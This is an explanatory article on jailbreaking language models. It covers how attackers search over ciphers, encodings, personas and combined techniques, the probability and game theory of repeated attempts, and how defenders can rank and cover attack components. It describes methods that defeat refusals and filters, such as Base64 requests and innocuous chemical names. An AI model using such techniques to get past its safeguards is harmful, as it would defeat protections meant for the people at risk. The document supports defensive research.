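# Attacker search over cheap input transformations and the defender's coverage problem

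## Why one success is enough for the attacker

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model give an answer its developer trained it not to give. Many jailbreaks take little skill. Someone whose request was refused can put it in another form, such as a different language, a simple cipher, a fictional frame or a few scrambled letters, and keep trying until one version works. Each new version takes almost no effort and the attacker needs only one to succeed, so the developer has to make the model handle every version correctly, including those nobody has thought of yet.

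### Models, refusals and filters

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. The same question can therefore get two different answers when it is sent twice.

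Pretraining on an enormous and varied body of text gives such a model most of its abilities, further training teaches it to follow instructions, and refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. The model then has a strong tendency to refuse these requests, but it can still fail to refuse on a given attempt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests in plain wording to four small open models, 20 times each, under varying temperatures and random seeds. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full compliance across the 20 attempts.

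A refusal can fail in its first few words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled one small model at temperature 2, a very high setting, on requests it refused at temperature zero. In 43% of the samples, the answer diverged from its usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those answers no longer began like any known refusal. Losing the refusal opening doesn't by itself make an answer harmful, but it removes the most common way of declining.

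Many developers therefore put filters around the model. An input filter checks the request, and an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such a pair at the AI company Anthropic by training additional language models to recognise forbidden content. Filters also block some legitimate requests. The share of legitimate requests they block is the false-positive rate, and keeping it low limits how strict a filter can be.

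To count successes, researchers must also judge whether each answer was harmful. With thousands of answers to read, they mostly use an automated grader, which is another language model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. It depends heavily on what the grader counts as a success, and two published rates can differ for that reason alone. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the field has no standard definition of success: some studies count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt, and others require an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose.

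### One request in three forms

A harmless question shows what an attacker varies.

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | How long should I boil an egg? |
| Re-encoded, each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet | Ubj ybat fubhyq V obvy na rtt? |
| Embedded in a document format | A recipe card listing "Dish: boiled egg" and "Time: ____", with a request to complete the card |

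A capable model can recover the same question from all three. A transformation is a change of form that leaves the meaning recoverable. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call each basic attack technique a primitive in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI. Primitives include transformations as well as devices such as a made-up persona or a false claim of authority. A composition combines two or more primitives in one input, for example a recipe card whose entries are in cipher. The attacker must still choose how far to move the letters, which fields the card has and which of them to encode. Fixing every such choice gives a variant, a finished text that the attacker can send and a grader can score.

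Coverage is the share of an attacker's possible variants that the defence handles correctly. It is hard to establish because the number of variants grows so quickly. Timm and colleagues started from 67 primitives and counted more than 100 million valid variants.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

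P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model refuses 99 times out of 100, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 1%. The chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100, and 95% after 300. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product of p and the number of attempts, N. A defence that cuts p to a tenth therefore only makes the attacker send ten times as many variants for about the same chance of success.

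By the same formula, a defender who wants to keep the chance of any success below 5% over 10,000 attempts must keep p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, under about one in 195,000. Attackers can realistically make that many attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request and got harmful answers to at least half the requests on every text model they tried.

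Both assumptions behind the formula are false in practice, and it helps to know in which direction each one misleads.

The first assumption is that p is the same for every request. Larsen's results are evidence against this, since the outcome never changed for most of those requests. Hughes and colleagues also found that requests which took many attempts on one model tended to take many on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. If half of all requests have a p of 2% and the other half have a p of zero, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts succeed on 43% of requests instead of 63%, and no number of attempts can raise the figure above 50%. Whenever p varies between requests, the average success rate is lower than the formula gives for the mean p.

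The second assumption is that variants succeed or fail independently. Variants that differ only in a trivial detail tend to succeed or fail together. If 100 variants fall into ten families, and all the variants in a family have the same outcome, the attacker has really made ten attempts, and the chance of success drops from 63% to about 10%. Attackers can also break independence to their advantage by using each refusal to choose the next variant. The formula therefore gives a fair estimate, though often too high, for an attacker who sends variants blindly, but an attacker who learns from refusals can exceed it.

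Repeated attempts raise the chance of a grading error as well as the chance of a real success. The grader that Timm and colleagues used wrongly flagged 2.3% of answers that were not successful jailbreaks. If these errors were independent, 100 failed attempts would still produce at least one false success about 90% of the time. To catch such errors, Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves. The grader in the MLCommons benchmark erred much more often, flagging 37.9% of safe answers and missing 16.4% of harmful ones, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating its absolute rates as precise.

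### Why refusal does not follow meaning

The arithmetic takes p as given and doesn't explain why a disguised request should get an answer when the plain one is refused nearly every time. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an explanation they called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far larger and more varied range of text than refusal training does, so a model learns to read some forms of text, such as ciphers, in which it was never trained to refuse. When a request arrives in one of those forms, the model can understand it but may not refuse it.

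Tests by Wei and colleagues on 32 harmful requests fit this account. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave a harmful answer to 3% of the requests in plain form and to 34% when the whole exchange was in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3% in both cases, but only because it could not make sense of the encoded text, and 91% of its answers in Base64 were neither a refusal nor on topic. GPT-4's greater ability therefore made it vulnerable to an attack that the weaker model could not process. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because outsiders could not inspect how either company had trained its models.

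They described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which an attacker pits the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions against its training to refuse. Attackers can exploit both weaknesses at once. A combination of several simple techniques drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the requests, far more than any of those techniques did alone.

Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, blocked one class of attack completely but had almost no protection from an attacker who could choose another. It refused every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against that class. But at least one of the 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests, and three attacks were enough to get harmful answers to 99% of a second set of 317 requests.

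*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this explanation to combinations of techniques. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the combination lies outside what its safety training covered. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of transformed ones. The plain rate is high partly because they kept only requests that at least two models had answered unsafely in screening. The rate was 35.7% for role-play and templates, 32.8% for structured wrappers, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encodings and small perturbations. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to transformed requests than to plain ones.

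The data do not show whether refusal training has taught models to refuse encoded requests. A model may recognise the trick, or it may fail to decode the text, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. In the second case, the next, more capable model could be more vulnerable because it may be able to decode the text. Maple and colleagues could not tell these cases apart.

Filters have the same problem. Wei and colleagues argued that a safety mechanism has to be about as sophisticated as the model it guards, because a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Even a capable filter can miss some disguises if it sees only the request or only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that attackers had the model use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the question.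 The paper's newer filter reads the request and the answer together.

### Three goals that need different amounts of success

"The model can be jailbroken" may describe any of three achievements, and a defence can fail against one while holding against another.

The attacker's least demanding goal is a single harmful answer to a single request. The formula describes this case, where one success is enough provided the attacker can recognise it.

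A reliable technique for one request is harder to find, because a variant found by luck often fails when the attacker sends it again. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful inputs again, they got a harmful answer on average only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit found in *The Great Pretender* (2026) that measured success can fall by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak has to work on more than one attempt. An expert may not care, since an expert can resend the input until a good answer appears, but unreliability is a real obstacle for a novice, who cannot easily tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one.

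The third goal is a universal jailbreak, one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on it because a project such as making a chemical weapon raises many questions, and a novice would need detailed, reliable answers to nearly all of them. Suppose the project needs ten answers. With 100 attempts per question and a p of 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting each answer and about a 1% chance of getting all ten. With 269 attempts per question, the chance of getting all ten rises to 50%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the hardest one determines how many attempts the attacker needs. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker doesn't have to start a new search for every question.

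Studies define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten of their test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks on an early version of the system, no invited participant met this standard, though some did extract harmful information. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar outcome for their newest system. About 198,000 attempts yielded one serious vulnerability but no technique that answered all eight test questions, while the filters flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. They add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and considerable effort, did find universal jailbreaks for an earlier version.

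Timm and colleagues counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous domains. In July 2026, they tested 1,000 randomly chosen variants and found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some developers are therefore far ahead of others. Even so, a random sample of 1,000 with no hits is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 0.3% of the pool working, which would be 300,000 variants in a pool of 100 million. The test also excluded all attacks that adapt to the target's responses. A defender can evidently stay ahead of a particular search for a time, but it is unclear whether a defender can ever catch up for good, because attackers gain new forms to try with each new ability of the model.

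## Setting out the game between attacker and defender

The formula for repeated attempts leaves out the resources an attempt takes, the value of a harmful answer to the attacker, and what the defender loses by refusing too often. These quantities determine whether anyone makes the N attempts. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on someone else's decisions, can include them.

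### Players, moves and payoffs

Spam filters faced this problem long before chatbots did. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it. The filter gained 1 point for each correct label and lost 1 for each spam message it let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocked, depending on the experiment. The spammer gained 20 points for each message delivered and lost 1 for each word added to disguise it, so adding more than 20 words to a message never made sense.

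An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged, and all 481 once the spammer added words. A filter designed around the spammer's best reply missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The test favored the defender, because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and the spammer did not expect the filter to adapt.

Jailbreaking has the same ingredients.

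| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Chooses the training, the filters and how strict they are | Chooses which variants to send and when to stop |
| Information | Sees a mass of legitimate traffic with some attacks in it | Sees each refusal or answer, but usually not the filters |
| Budget | The false-positive rate that users will tolerate, plus computing and staff | The attempt budget, N |
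| Cost | Loses from each blocked legitimate request and each harmful answer | Pays c per attempt, including the work of judging the answer |
| Gain | Earns from each legitimate request answered | Gets a value v from a harmful answer |

This game is not zero-sum, although many theorems about such games assume that one side's gain is always the other side's loss. A false positive hurts the defender without helping the attacker, and the attacker's spending on attempts is not a gain for the defender.

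The main results are easy to check in a small version of the game. Suppose there are 20 classes of transformation, and the defence refuses every harmful request in 18 of them and none in the other two. The defender stops at 18 because the check for each class wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate requests, and the developer will accept at most 0.9% in total. The attacker knows the 20 classes but not which two are undefended, so a single random try has a 10% chance of success.

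### Moving first and moving second

If the attacker announced a class before the defender chose what to cover, the defender would cover that class and the attack would always fail. If the defender chose first and the attacker could see the choice, the attacker would use a class the defender had left uncovered and always succeed. When both choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because the defender would want to cover whatever class the attacker picked, and the attacker would then want to switch.

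Both sides can escape this by choosing at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If the defender picks the two open classes at random, each class has a 10% chance of being open, so the attacker's chance of success is at most 10%. If the attacker picks one of the 20 classes at random, the chance of success is 10% whatever the defender covers. The value of the game for a single try is therefore 10%. The defender's strategy is called minimax because it minimises the attacker's maximum chance of success.

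*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) gives a practical reason to prefer a minimax strategy. The strategy's guarantee holds however the attacker plays, so the defender does not need to assume that the attacker is rational. The defender can even publish the strategy's probabilities, as long as the actual draw stays secret.

In practice the defender moves first. A developer releases a system and attackers then probe it, which makes this a Stackelberg game. Attackers see only the system's replies, not its coverage, but they learn a little more about the coverage from each reply.

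*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved similar results for image classifiers, which attackers fool by making tiny changes to the pixels. If the attacker incurs at least a small penalty for altering images, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best reply to the other. Retraining a classifier against the best attack on it always leaves a different attack that works. The paper also showed that an attack tailored to a known classifier beats any attack designed to work on all classifiers, so the attacker gains from moving second.

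Their remedy was to add a second classifier, trained as the best reply to the attack on the first, and to pick between the two at random for each image. With suitable probabilities, this mixture has a better worst case than the first classifier alone. The proof covers only attackers who do not randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) let both sides randomise and proved that the order of moves then doesn't matter, as in the 20-class game, where the value is 10% whoever commits first.

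Conversations add more moves to the game. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game played turn by turn. In each round the defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it and writes the next prompt. A reply that declines but offers a safer tip avoids failure in that round, but it can give the attacker something to build on, so a defender who looks only one move ahead may choose badly. Looking further ahead is difficult because free text allows far too many possible follow-ups to list. An attacker can also abandon a conversation that is going badly and start another, using what the first one revealed.

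### How far randomness slows a search

With several tries, the attacker's best plan against fixed coverage is to use a different class each time. The chance that ten different classes all turn out to be covered is

(18/20) × (17/19) × … × (9/11) = (10 × 9)/(20 × 19) ≈ 24%

so ten tries succeed 76% of the time. Nineteen tries always succeed, because they leave out only one class and two are open. On average the first success comes on the seventh try.

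If the defender redraws the 18 covered classes for every try, a refusal gives the attacker no information about the next draw. The attacker then has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and the first success takes ten tries on average. Randomising slows the search, but 44 tries still give the attacker a 99% chance of success.

| What the attacker sends | Success against fixed coverage | Success when coverage is redrawn each time |
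|---|---|---|
| One try | 10% | 10% |
| Ten different classes | 76% | 65% |
| Nineteen different classes | 100% | 86% |
| The same class ten times | 10% | 65% |

The last row shows a case where redrawing helps the attacker. An attacker who keeps repeating a single trick usually fails against fixed coverage but often succeeds when coverage changes. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, named this the Nag Factor, after children who ask until a parent gives in. They studied a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on its label. At every setting they tried, as the attacker resubmitted the same image, the defence's accuracy fell below that of a version with the noise fixed in advance. Language models that draw their words at random have the same weakness.

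Redrawing coverage helps much more against reuse. Under fixed coverage, an attacker who has found an open class can use it for every later request. Ten requests then take about 16 tries on average, seven for the first and one for each of the rest. If coverage changes with every try, they take about 100. A randomised defence therefore gives a single request little protection but makes a universal jailbreak considerably harder to find.

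This assumes that the defender has a working check for each of the 20 classes but cannot run them all at once. If two classes are open because nobody has thought of them, they stay open in every draw, and randomising over the other 18 only opens more classes. The small number of classes also exaggerates the difference between 76% and 65%. With 100 million variants, an attacker searching blindly will almost never repeat one, so avoiding repeats gains almost nothing.

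Pinot and colleagues built a randomised mixture of two image classifiers. On a standard set of small photographs, it classified 55% of attacked images correctly, against 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then found a flaw in the attack used for that comparison. The attack targeted a kind of average of the two classifiers, so it could miss a change that would have fooled one of them. When Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked the classifiers one after the other, the mixture did worse than the single classifier.

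Saving computation is still an argument for randomising. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes that a leading method of combining several classifiers needs four times the computation of one, whereas a randomised defence runs only the classifier it draws. Lucas and colleagues also found some benefit from randomness in a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it. Accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, so very little randomness was needed for most of the benefit.

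### What refusals teach the attacker

In the 20-class game a refusal rules out one class, but a refusal from a real filter may rule out much more, depending on how the filter decides. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how many queries an attacker needs when the filter is hidden and the attacker sees only which messages get through. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one permitted message, and looks for the permitted message that requires the fewest or easiest changes.

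An attacker can learn some filters' rules with few queries. Suppose a filter looks at 20 yes-or-no features and blocks a message only if a certain combination of them is present. There are more than a million possible messages, but an attacker can learn the rule in 20 queries by changing one feature of a blocked message at a time and noting which changes let it through. A filter that permits only two messages is at the other extreme. An attacker who has one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponentially large number of possibilities.

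Many spam filters of the time were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word and blocked messages whose total was too high. Lowd and Meek proved that for these filters the number of queries an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If all word changes count equally, the attacker is sure to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

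They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Attackers who could alter 1,000 common words needed a median of 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With 23,000 words to choose from, they needed 261,000 and 119,000 queries. The messages they found typically required at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The medians exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the attacker never found a useful starting point.

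A jailbreaker would probably need fewer queries than the attacker Lowd and Meek studied, since any working variant will do, even if it isn't the best one. Lowd and Meek also chose their algorithms because they were easy to analyze, not because they used few queries. On the other hand, their filters never changed and always gave the same verdict on the same message, and they left open what would happen with noisy or frequently retrained filters. A language model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on another, so the attacker might have to repeat a query to learn anything from it.

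Two defences can cover the same share of variants, yet an attacker may need far more attempts to get past one than the other, because the defences can differ in how much the attacker learns about other variants from the outcome of one.

### When an attack does not pay

Suppose that each attempt costs c and succeeds with the same probability p, and that the attacker continues until one works. Call the expected total cost E. The attacker pays c for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start with the same expected cost ahead:

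E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p

In the simplest model, if a harmful answer is worth v to the attacker, the attack is worthwhile only if v is greater than c/p, the expected cost of a break. A failed attempt doesn't change this calculation, so an attacker who knows p either never starts or keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. An attacker who is unsure of p may reasonably quit after a run of failures, because they suggest that p is low.

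In the 20-class game with redrawn coverage, p is 10%. At $2 a try, the expected cost is $20, so an attacker who values the answer at $15 will stay away even though two classes are always open. Fixed coverage does not deter the same attacker, because the search takes seven tries on average and costs $14. The first try alone loses money on average, but each refusal rules out a class and improves the odds of the next try.

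A defender can therefore win without full coverage by keeping c/p above v, the value of the answer to the attacker. Cutting p to a tenth multiplies c/p by ten. The defender can also raise c, for instance with bans and rate limits, or lower v by making the answers less reliable. Once the attacker has given up, making the defense stricter adds false positives without preventing any more attacks.

How much protection this gives depends on who is attacking. Assuming each attempt costs one cent, a p of one in 195,000 means an attacker would expect to spend about $1,950 to succeed. That would deter someone who is merely curious, but not a well-funded group that wants a weapon. The real values of c and p have to be measured.

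An attacker can also reuse an open class, so the attacker should weigh the price of the search against the total value of the requests it serves. For 100 requests worth $15 each, that is $1,500. Publishing a working technique cuts the price for everyone else to roughly the cost of one attempt. The value v also doesn't measure damage. An answer may be worth little to the person who obtains it and still cause serious harm, so the attacks that are cheapest to deter are not necessarily the ones that matter most.

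Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, derive a different condition by adding repair. Their attacker and defender race to find the same vulnerability. The defender finds it at rate m, and the attacker finds it at rate r for each unit of effort. If the attacker finds it first, the exploit works until the defender repairs the vulnerability, which happens at rate μ and takes 1/μ on average.

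A small amount of effort wins this race with a probability of about r/m per unit, and winning is worth v/μ, where v is now the value per unit of time. If c is the cost of a unit of effort, attacking does not pay when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

The defender can deter attacks by finding vulnerabilities sooner, repairing them faster, or both. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, v is 4 and every other quantity starts at 1, and the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both of the defender's rates ends the attacks. But deterrence can cost more than it saves. For one set of prices, the defender's cheapest policy leaves the attacker a one-in-three chance of success. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers to show how the model behaves and did not take them from data on real attacks.

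Several of the model's assumptions fit jailbreaking poorly. The model's attacker commits all the effort in advance, whereas a real attacker spends effort one attempt at a time and can stop as soon as one works. The model's attacker also knows how quickly the defender finds and repairs vulnerabilities, which developers rarely disclose. Most importantly, the model assumes that the attacker gains value from an exploit over time. That suits continuing abuse such as fraud, but someone who wanted a single set of dangerous instructions keeps them after the repair.

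Majumdar and Chavan also prove that a defender will eventually cover every attack on a finite list. The proof assumes that testing always has some minimum chance of finding each attack not yet covered, that every repair works, and that later updates never undo a repair. They acknowledge that the last assumption is difficult to meet, since further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

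Even if all three conditions hold, the attacker has an advantage. Suppose both sides in the 20-class game test the classes in random order without repeating any. The attacker needs to find only one of the two open classes, which takes seven tests on average. The defender has to find both, which takes 14 on average.

### Red-teaming and retraining as best replies

Developers attack their own systems, a practice known as red-teaming, and retrain them on what they find. The double-oracle algorithm is an idealised version of this cycle. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) devised it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for a robot crossing a building while an opponent decides where to place hidden cameras. The algorithm applies to jailbreaking as follows.

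1. Each side starts with a short list of strategies, perhaps one attack and one version of the defence.
2. Solve the game restricted to those lists. The solution is a mixed strategy for each side.
3. Find the attack that does best against the defender's mixture, and the defence that does best against the attacker's mixture. Add each to its list.
4. Repeat until neither side finds anything new.

The procedure must end if the number of strategies is finite, because the lists cannot grow forever. When it ends, neither side can improve against the other's mixture, so both mixtures are minimax strategies for the full game. Each round also gives upper and lower bounds on the value of the game, so the players can stop early with a known margin of error.

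In the robot experiments, with between 16 and 328 camera placements, the algorithm finished in 14 to 47 rounds. It finished quickly because most of the robot's possible paths were pointless detours that it never added to its list. In the 20-class game, however, the attacker's minimax strategy uses all 20 classes equally, so an attacker who starts with one class and adds one per round needs at least 19 rounds. By the same argument, if 100 million variants were equally good and had nothing in common, the attacker would need almost 100 million rounds. In some games with hidden information and many moves, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game.

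Developers stop long before the game reaches equilibrium, so the balance between attacker and defender up to that point matters more to them than the equilibrium itself. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their compute.

The proof also requires the best possible reply in every round. In real red-teaming, the red team finds a good attack and retraining produces a better model, but neither is necessarily the best possible. McMahan and colleagues assumed that the robot cannot detect the cameras and adjust its path, and they warn that their plans are suboptimal where it can. A jailbreaker can adjust in this way, because each refusal shows that an attempt failed.

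A developer who replaces each version with the next also loses the part of the double oracle algorithm that makes it converge, which is keeping every earlier strategy and responding to a mixture of them. Dalvi and colleagues let a spam filter and a spammer each respond only to the other's latest move. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail until the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words, the filter went back to associating them with legitimate mail, and the spammer started using them again. The filter's performance alternated between the same two levels and never reached an equilibrium.

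## Counting the transformations and finding which ones matter

In the 20-class game, both sides knew the full list of classes. A real defender has to write that list and then find out which combinations are worth testing.

### Writing down the space

Timm and colleagues sort their 67 primitives by the part each one plays in an attack.

| Group | Number | Part in the attack | Choices open to the attacker |
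|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategies | 23 | Carry the harmful request, for example as a gap in a document | 23 (exactly one) |
| Augmentations | 21 | Support the request without carrying it, for example with a persona | 2^21 = 2,097,152 (any selection) |
| Transforms | 17 | Re-encode the text or turn it into an image | 18 (one or none) |
| Follow-ups | 6 | Send a fixed message after the model's first answer | 7 (one or none) |

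"Augmentation" usually means altered copies of training data, but here it means a component of an attack, so "add-on" is a less confusing name.

Multiplying the last column gives 23 × 2^21 × 18 × 7, or about 6.1 billion combinations. Timm and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of these are valid. The add-ons contribute most to the total because each additional one doubles it, whereas one more core strategy would raise it by only 4%. If an attacker could apply two transforms in sequence, the 18 transform choices would become 290 and the total would grow sixteenfold. The 6.1 billion also excludes the settings within each component, such as how far a cipher moves each letter.

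The total exaggerates the variety, because most of these combinations include many add-ons that no person would think to use together. Only 4.5 million, about one in 1,340, have three add-ons or fewer.

Two papers from 2024 had already shown how a program could generate compositions. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) defined a formal language in which an attack is a short program that passes a request through a series of text-changing functions, each with its own settings. A language model then wrote new programs in the style of earlier successful ones. This search produced 15,891 new attacks on six models, and 2,656 of them had an estimated success rate of 40% or more. The estimates are rough because the search scored each attack on only five requests. An attack that works on 20% of requests would reach 40% in such a test about a quarter of the time.

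The language accepts any function that turns one text into another, so it can describe an unlimited number of transformations. When Doumbouya and colleagues limited the search to two general-purpose building blocks, which can express any of these transformations, it found significantly weaker attacks than when it could also use named techniques. A list of known techniques leaves out most possible transformations but seems to include many of the ones that make a search effective.

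Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, built a library of 20 reversible text transformations and chained them together. There are 7,220 ordered chains of two or three different transformations, and thousands remain after excluding orders that make no sense. By trying 25 random chains per request, Huang got harmful answers to between 84% and 91% of 320 requests on five models then in use.

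On every model, the 20 single transformations together also broke many more requests than the best of them alone. Huang concluded that they exploit different weaknesses, in which case each might need its own defence. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because twenty attempts would break more requests than one even if they all exploited the same weakness, as long as chance affected each outcome.

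### How much of the space is usable

A variant is useful to an attacker only if the model can still understand it. Timm and colleagues allow just one transform per variant because chaining transforms tends to produce text that models cannot understand.

Readable combinations often fail as well. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple techniques to 520 harmful requests and tested the results on three models. Most pairs did no better than their techniques did alone. Sometimes the two techniques interfered with each other, and sometimes one undid the other, leaving only one in the text. A small fraction of pairs did better than either technique alone, but which pairs did so depended on the model.

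Stronger models can read text under more of the possible transformations. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models multiple-choice science questions under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the number of readable transformations is probably larger now.

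Models still tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text (the rank correlation was 0.69), and the loss was generally largest on questions that needed a lot of reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model has to act over many steps, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

These figures measure only whether a model can answer a disguised question, so they don't show whether it will answer a harmful one. A model that can read a disguise may also recognise it as a trick. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings, since they have more opportunity to notice what the attacker is doing. The number of transformations a model can understand can therefore grow while the number that jailbreak it shrinks, and a defender has to measure both.

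### Ranking the components

Running hundreds of millions of variants is infeasible, but a random sample is enough to rank the primitives. Timm and colleagues calculate a marginal lift for each primitive, which is the success rate of the random variants that include it minus the success rate of those without it. Because the primitives were sampled independently, every variant contributes to the estimate for every primitive.

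Some primitives had a lift near or below zero. An experienced red-teamer who left these out and relied on a small set with positive lifts found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at about 12 times the rate of random search. An attacker who knows which primitives matter therefore searches a far smaller space than the full set of transformations.

The ranking depends partly on the model. Some primitives helped against both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only in some cases. Doumbouya and colleagues likewise found that the best attacks on one model were rarely as effective on the others.

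Marginal lift can also miss components that work only together. Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time when k add-ons are all present and never otherwise, and each add-on appears independently in half of the variants. Each add-on then has a lift of 40%/2^(k−1). That is 20 percentage points when k is two but only 2.5 points when k is five, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

### Covering every pair with a few tests

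Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many options. One of their standard tools is the covering array, a list of tests in which, for any t of the options, every combination of their values appears at least once. The number t is called the strength of the array.

With four add-ons and a strength of two, five tests are enough, compared with 16 for all combinations. One test has no add-ons, and each of the other four leaves out only one, a different one each time. For any two add-ons, at least one test contains both, one contains only the first, one contains only the second, and one contains neither.

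For pairs of on/off choices, mathematicians know the exact minimum. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give it as the smallest n that satisfies

C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

where n is the number of tests, k is the number of choices, C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. For 21 add-ons, seven tests are too few because C(6, 4) is 15. Eight are enough because C(7, 4) is 35. Eight tests therefore cover every pair of settings, against 2,097,152 tests for every full combination. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011) credit Rényi with the proof for even n, and Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, with the proof for all n.

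One of the eight tests has no add-ons. Each add-on goes into four of the other seven, and no two add-ons go into the same four. Any two add-ons appear together in at least one test, because 4 + 4 is more than 7. Each also appears in at least one test without the other, because their sets of four differ.

Covering larger combinations takes more tests, though still far fewer than covering everything. Lawrence and colleagues list these sizes for 12 on/off choices:

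| What the tests cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 7 |
| Every three | 15 |
| Every four | 24 |
| Every five | Between 48 and 64 |
| Every six | Between 96 and 128 |
| All 12 together | 4,096 |

For a fixed strength (the number of add-ons tested together), the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of add-ons. With 21 add-ons, 957 tests are enough to cover every on/off setting of every group of six. There are about 3.5 million such settings, and a random list of 957 tests misses fewer than one of them on average. At least one list must therefore miss none.

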